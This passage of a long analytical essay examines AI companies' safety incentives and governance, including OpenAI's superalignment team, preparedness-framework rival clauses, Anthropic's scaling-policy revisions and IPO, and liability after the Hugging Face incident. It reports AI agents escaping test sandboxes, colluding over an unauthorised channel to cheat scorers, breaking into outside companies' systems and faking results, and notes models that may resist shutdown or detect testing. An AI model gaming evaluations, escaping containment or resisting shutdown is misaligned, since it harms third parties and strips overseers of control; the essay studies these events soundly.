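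Nobody made clear how to count the 20%. According to Quartz, one person told reporters that it could have meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power, the team would have received 20 units a year under the first reading and five under the second. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so either amount would soon have become a small part of the total. If the company's computing power quadrupled every year, 20 units would be 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two.

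Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that its total never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, and most research teams at an AI company would like more chips than they get, but Leike also complained publicly about a shortage of computing power when he resigned in May 2024. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Sutskever resigned the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024).

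The team did produce some research in its ten months, including a study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. OpenAI also started a $10 million programme of grants for outside researchers. Even so, the pledge is a good test of what the company did when safety competed with its products, because it could not use the chips it gave the team to train or run a product. If the team had learned how to control very advanced AI, every other developer would have benefited too, so OpenAI alone would have paid for a public good.

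At least eight more people who had worked on safety had left by August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Fortune (2024), which reported the departures, also quoted Leike's remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Some of those who left took a financial risk. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists revealed it, and he kept his shares.

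### Weaker rules if a rival has none

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

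In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published the same day, OpenAI called this a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025).

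The clause makes some sense even for a company that counts all the harm it might do to others. Suppose a cyberattack would cause $100 billion in damage, and OpenAI's safeguards lower its probability from 10% to 2%. The safeguards are worth $8 billion to society. Now suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Attackers will use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards might lower the probability only from 11% to 10%, which makes them worth $1 billion. If they cost $3 billion in lost sales and useful work, they are worth having only before the rival's release. In the formula for safety spending, the release makes the effect of OpenAI's precautions (Δp) much smaller but doesn't change the damage (H) or OpenAI's share of it (s).

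If several developers have the same rule, the least careful one could effectively set the standard for everyone. For example, if safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with two careful companies at 80 and a careless one at 20, both careful companies could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the careless one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company could truthfully say that its own safeguards made little difference once the others had relaxed theirs.

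A threat to match a rival can also discourage cheating, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. A developer would gain less by cutting its safeguards if it expected its competitors to do the same. The threat works only if the developer cares about the extra danger or the lost advantage, and a company that doubts the danger may welcome looser rules everywhere.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision to relax a requirement. A group of senior staff gives advice but cannot block the decision by delaying it. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The clause therefore depends heavily on the judgement of the chief executive, who is also responsible for keeping up with the rival.

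OpenAI has also applied the framework when doing so was expensive. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* classified OpenAI's new model Astra as the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, which required stronger safeguards. By then the company was rewriting the framework, after another of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on hold. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI gave up much more here than it did for the superalignment team, though by this time its models were far more capable and the public was watching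 closely.

### The charity becomes a shareholder

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to offer investors ordinary shares, and proposed a plan under which the charity would give up control of the business. It dropped the change of control in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both states supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan.

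In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the cap on profits. Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many were developing it.

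A 26% stake would not normally give the foundation control. It has control because it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The attorneys general added conditions on safety:

- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model.
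- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, and within a year the foundation had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

These powers are stronger than a promise in a charter, because the states can act if OpenAI breaks its agreement. But at first most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the safety committee relies on the company for much of its information. The directors who dismissed Altman had clear legal power to do so, but they could not make the decision last.

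The foundation would also find it easier to stop a release if it owned no OpenAI shares. At the end of 2025 it held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If stopping a release lowered the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose at least $1.4 billion. That is more than the $1 billion in grants it had approved over eight months, as reported in December by IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times article.

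The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 it owned at the end of the year. Its spending has risen steeply since. At $1 billion a year, it would still need 25 years to spend the $25 billion it promised, only part of which is for safety.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He had a competing company by then, and in 2018 he had proposed a for-profit structure that he would run, though neither fact shows whether his accusation was right.

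Musk's case against OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland, California, in May 2026. The jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted their verdict. The jurors found that Musk had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose as a charity (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested he would struggle to overturn a finding of fact, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

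The lawsuit gave one of OpenAI's first donors no say over how the organization used his gift, while the attorneys general won binding conditions without a trial.

### Whether concern gave way to capital

Musk and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a combined $68 million. According to Tom's Hardware, the company closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, almost 1,800 times as much. OpenAI could not have kept up with the leading AI companies on donations alone, and investors wanted fewer limits in return for their money. OpenAI has removed its profit cap, and the directors who challenged Altman lost.

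Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the deletion to the 2024 filing, which cut the statement from several sentences to one. The deletion is weak evidence, since the charter still has a section on long-term safety. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*).

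Yet the founders' concern had a lasting effect through the legal form they chose, which has so far protected the mission better than their continued goodwill did. Largely because they chose to start a charity in 2015, a charity now appoints the directors of one of the leading AI developers, and its safety committee can stop a release. Nobody could have bought the right to appoint Google's directors for $68 million. OpenAI's leaders were ready to give up the charity's control in 2024, and the attorneys general could intervene only because charity law applied.

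Whether this influence has made AI safer depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. Google had powerful language models before 2022 but was slow to release them. It sped up after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In most of the race models, an extra competitor makes disaster more likely, and in Gan's model the effect is large. OpenAI would have to be much more careful than its rivals, or make them more careful, to offset the added risk.

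It did make some contributions of that kind. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers across the industry adopted the method, which made models less likely to give harmful answers. It also made them much more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

Altman argued in 2015 that somebody would build advanced AI anyway. If he was right, OpenAI may have sped up its arrival only slightly, while giving a charity some control over a technology that Google might otherwise have dominated. But the founders were afraid of a race to build AI, and they helped to start one if Google would have moved slowly without a challenger.

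## Anthropic and competition on safety

Dario Amodei wrote most of the charter in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to AGI first, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In 2021, he and six other former OpenAI employees founded a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They hoped that a company at the front of the field could make the rest of it safer.

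### How the race to the top is supposed to work

People who worry about competition in AI often expect a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do or might. Amodei thinks competition can also push firms to be safer, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that calls for slower AI development, explains how. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create the same pressure, and rivals can also use any safety technique that Anthropic publishes.

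If Amodei is right, a safety practice can pay for itself even when the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Suppose that each year a safeguard costs Anthropic $50 million and saves it only $10 million in expected harm. On those figures alone, a selfish company would not adopt it. But if the safeguard also attracts researchers worth $60 million a year to the company, the benefits exceed the cost, and a rival that loses those researchers has a reason to copy it.

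However, the reward depends on what recruits notice and admire, which may not be what lowers the risk most. The reward also shrinks as rivals adopt the same practices, because recruits then have less reason to prefer Anthropic. The blogger thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice whether or not it influenced them.

### What rivals copied

The best evidence of copying is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first published in September 2023. The policy ties Anthropic's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had such policies by March 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since written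 similar requirements into their rules.

Anthropic cannot take all the credit for its rivals' safety policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls developing the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and pitching it to AI developers. In May 2024, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies. Rivals might therefore have adopted them even if no recruit had mentioned Anthropic's.

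Two newer practices also spread. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way, but by November thezvi had praised risk reports from OpenAI and, on some occasions, Google. Anthropic also promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. thezvi writes that neither company has given the evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

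Some developers have copied very little. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have no full safety framework. *Don't Rely on a Race to the Top* calls this the "adoption problem", meaning that competition can make companies safer without making all of them safe enough. Uneven adoption may be good enough for everyday errors, since customers of a careful company get a better product even if other companies are careless, but it is not enough to prevent an engineered pandemic, because an attacker needs only one model without safeguards.

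Weaker rules may spread the same way stronger ones do. In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself more freedom to lower its safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework six months later. There is no public evidence that OpenAI was copying Anthropic, but the precedent made the change easier to defend.

### The leader speeds up the others

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A rival that sees Anthropic succeed may copy its safety practices, but it will also try to build a better model.

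Anthropic's founders were speeding up AI before they started the company. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerators*, a critical essay on the founders' record, puts this work first among the ways they hastened AI development. thezvi argues that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and because Amodei admits that a company in second place can also lead by example.

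In Gan's model, adding a third laboratory cuts the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 47% to 25%. The newcomer's example would have to nearly double that lower chance just to undo the harm of joining. The true effect of Anthropic's arrival may be much smaller, since its founders would probably have gone on building AI elsewhere.

Anthropic did hold back at least once. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but waited, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought waiting had hurt the company commercially. ChatGPT started the race anyway, so Anthropic's restraint probably delayed it very little.

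### The promise to pause

The first RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. When a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need a stricter level of protection. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global disaster. The October 2024 revision widened this exception to cover any competitor about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

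The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate to make the filters work. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic to work on the policy, believes the company would not have achieved such strong protection without it. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

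That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for this level so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to apply.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In terms of the spending formula, Anthropic was saying that its own restraint would have a small or even harmful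 effect on the risk (Δp).

Keeping the promise would soon have become very burdensome. Under the old policy, Anthropic would eventually have had to protect its models from theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Anthropic has described the cost of the third level of safeguards as reasonable, so it kept its policy while the burden was manageable and changed it before it had to meet the requirements of the next level.

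The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but that such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence. Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

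Anthropic had another reason for the change, which is harder to dismiss as convenient. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and hoped this evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models.

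### What remains of the promise

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models. These are models that can replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
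| Every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | To delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Matching careful competitors, as Anthropic promises to do, is how a firm behaves in an assurance game. But none of its promises requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation it says it wants to prepare for. A revision in April 2026 clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks it should.

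In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who had followed the policy closely believed Anthropic had broken its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

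Karnofsky replied to this kind of criticism on the day the policy changed. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But he accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. He thinks rigid promises can lead companies to spend heavily on the wrong precautions.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. A company that must pause when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it, and they would rather Anthropic admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would not honour. They still worry that it now sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They also point out that if no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Its later proposals for legislation and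 its political donations partly address that complaint.

The original promise might have been useful even if Anthropic had eventually broken it. Releasing a model in open violation of its own rules would have drawn more public attention to the danger than a report in which the company calls the risk high and explains why it is going ahead.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, so the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). Anthropic expected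 many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

A week later, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The public had therefore waited about two months for a model of that class.

Anthropic has not said how much the delay cost. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion. If a general release would have raised revenue by a tenth for two of those three months, the company gave up nearly $800 million in revenue, compared with an operating profit of $974 million for the quarter. The figure could be much lower, since large new models are expensive to run and Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to serve everyone.

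The restriction also had commercial benefits. It introduced Anthropic to organisations that run critical services and might become long-term customers, and it advertised the model's power. It probably spared the company some blame for cyberattacks. But the danger was at least partly real. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The group was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

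Most victims of such attacks would have been people outside the company, so a company that cared only about its own share of the harm would have had less reason to wait. Anthropic seems to have been more careful than self-interest required. But it was also ahead of its competitors, and a company in the lead can delay a product for two months without losing many customers to a better one. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival had already released an equally capable model.

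### Who controls the company

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's chief lawyer whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, because Anthropic was structured differently. It is a public benefit corporation, and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of its directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company.

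The Trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace a majority of the board that supervises him. The seven founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share.

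Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote either the Trust or the founders. But thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if enough employees support them. This would give Anthropic's founders and staff a formal way to prevail, which Altman and OpenAI's staff lacked. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

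Much therefore depends on what the founders want. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. After the share offering, Amodei held about 237 million shares, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price of $83. If a precaution lowered the share price by 1%, his shares would lose about $197 million in value, but only about $39 million of that would come from the shares he plans to keep.

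That could change a selfish founder's decision. In the earlier example, removing a 1% risk of death was worth $100 million to the founder, which is less than $197 million but more than $39 million. The pledge has less effect on the incentives of a founder who cares deeply about the charities, because a lower share price also leaves less to give away. It doesn't reduce the desire to win, and the founders keep control of the company even after they give the money away.

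### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

In the filing for the offering, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies, if any, had ever given investors such a warning about their own product. Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, including ordinary ones such as lawsuits, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. It acknowledged that its models might resist being shut down and could improve too quickly for it to test them properly. It also acknowledged that models can sometimes tell when they are being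 tested, which limits what the tests can show.

A warning like this is weak evidence of concern, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. thezvi thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the filing contained no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety.

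Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. Shareholders who bought anyway will find it harder to complain if it does. But it also told them that it faced pressure to keep releasing more capable models. According to thezvi, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

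Amodei sounded more willing on the day the shares began trading. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not give in to business or political pressure.

### Pressure without votes

Shareholders cannot order Anthropic to release a model, but its debts and contracts may make a long delay hard to afford. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Most of its customers pay by usage, so its income could fall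 quickly while its bills stayed the same.

Anthropic could probably afford to stop training for several months, and perhaps for a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and a related private sale brought in about $105 billion more. It could also keep selling its existing models during a pause. But a pause of several years, like the one its old policy might have required, could leave it unable to pay for the computers it has promised to rent.

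Some of Anthropic's investors have leverage that doesn't depend on votes. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of its shares, generally without votes. They also supply much of its computing power and sell competing models. Employees own shares too, and could leave for a rival if a long pause made those shares less valuable. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff had no votes either, but they forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back.

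## Harm to a third party and who pays for it

Outsiders have much less leverage over an AI company than its investors and staff do. When the company's system harms outsiders, they usually have to rely on the law or the company's goodwill. Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was in this position in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers.

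### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems, and had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The models were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they got out and searched other companies' systems for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

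The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of Hugging Face's code, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and software that the public downloads. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used four accounts at four other online services.

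Hugging Face had to deal with the immediate damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock to rebuild computers and replace credentials. The company also brought in outside investigators, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not tell a victim from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used a freely available Chinese model instead. Hugging Face did not argue against having such safeguards, which protect most people, even though they had made its own work harder.

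Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the attack a day later and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The current system benefits from hindsight, but OpenAI already had such monitors in July and did not run them on this test.

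OpenAI was also a victim, because the agents took full control of one of its research clusters. It had a selfish reason to watch them closely, but it still missed the danger. The managers who handled the July alarms did not know what the other team had seen in May.

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. OpenAI did not pay them for this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, so METR and Redwood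 did not check how much damage the agents did or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

OpenAI withdrew the model that had done most of the damage and paused some of its training. It now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, because nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were ones no OpenAI model had solved.

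### Victims who had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says three organisations were affected. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, attributes the access to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which had left the internet connection open. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three had not noticed the break-ins.

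Anthropic told the organisations and suspended its cybersecurity tests. It also halted some training for a time, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged.

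Meta's evidence comes from a report published in May 2026, for which Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The total includes escapes from test environments but also cases in which agents only faked their results, so it does not measure harm to outsiders.

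### What the developers lost

OpenAI used three million hours of computing on AI chips to investigate the attack. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the cost, though OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. The delays to its research probably cost much more. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay less for a company they did not trust.

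State governments added some pressure. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states had demanded answers from the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued OpenAI a subpoena. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena rests on a single consumer-protection law and demands, among other things, the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about a model test. This demand could make employees less willing to put such concerns in writing.

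Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Delangue later told CNN that the talks were going well and that he did not want to sue. He said his company had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

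Nobody has published an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and the $100 million was a request for future defences. Suppose Hugging Face and its users lost $5 million in staff time and repairs. OpenAI may have spent more than that on its investigation alone, so it could easily have lost more than Hugging Face did. But that spending does not compensate Hugging Face.

OpenAI's losses also depended heavily on publicity. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about the two organisations that had noticed nothing, and a less honest developer might have done so and lost nothing. Anthropic's decision to tell them is good evidence of its honesty, although OpenAI's admission nine days earlier had made it easier to come forward.

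### What a lawsuit can do

A lawsuit can raise s, the share of the harm that a company bears. If the household with the faulty stove knew that a court would make it pay for damage to its neighbours' flats too, it would buy the new stove.

The most obvious claim against OpenAI would be negligence. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the damage as a result. The missed warnings and unused monitors would help Hugging Face's case. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems, even when the systems act on their own.

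OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen such an attack before. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, points out that the next company will find it harder to say this. American courts also often refuse to award damages for negligence when the victim's losses are purely financial, as many of Hugging Face's may be.

A victim can also sue under product liability law, and can sometimes win without proving that the manufacturer was careless. This law suits a customer injured by a defective product, but it fits the Hugging Face attack badly because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never sold. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product, though it does under a European directive adopted in 2024.

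In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers should pay for the harm their systems do whether or not the developers were careless, a rule known as strict liability. He argues that negligence law rewards a company only for adopting precautions that are already well established. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to have a reason to look for new precautions as well.

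Weil thinks lawsuits work better for AI than for climate change. Economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne, so a carbon tax works better than lawsuits. It is hard to measure in advance how much danger an AI model adds, but investigators can often trace the harm afterwards, as they did at Hugging Face.

### Damage that no company can pay for

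Liability weakens when the damage exceeds what the company owns. A developer worth $800 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for at most 16% of it, and the company's value would probably collapse after such a disaster, leaving even less to pay with. For comparison, Fudan University puts OpenAI's 2026 valuation at $852 billion.

The company's incentive to prevent the disaster shrinks in the same proportion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $5 billion to society but only $800 million to the company's shareholders. If the precaution costs $3 billion, a selfish company won't take it. A start-up worth $8 billion would gain only $8 million from the same precaution, so liability gives small developers the least incentive to be careful.

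The threat of a lawsuit gives AI builders no reason to avoid causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Their only selfish reason for caution would be fear for their own lives. That fear offers much less protection against a disaster that kills millions of other people and bankrupts the company, because the company's managers could expect to survive. The law doesn't give them enough reason to prevent such a disaster either.

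### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a small disaster that could easily have been a huge one, he wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victims' losses, for the larger risk the company took.

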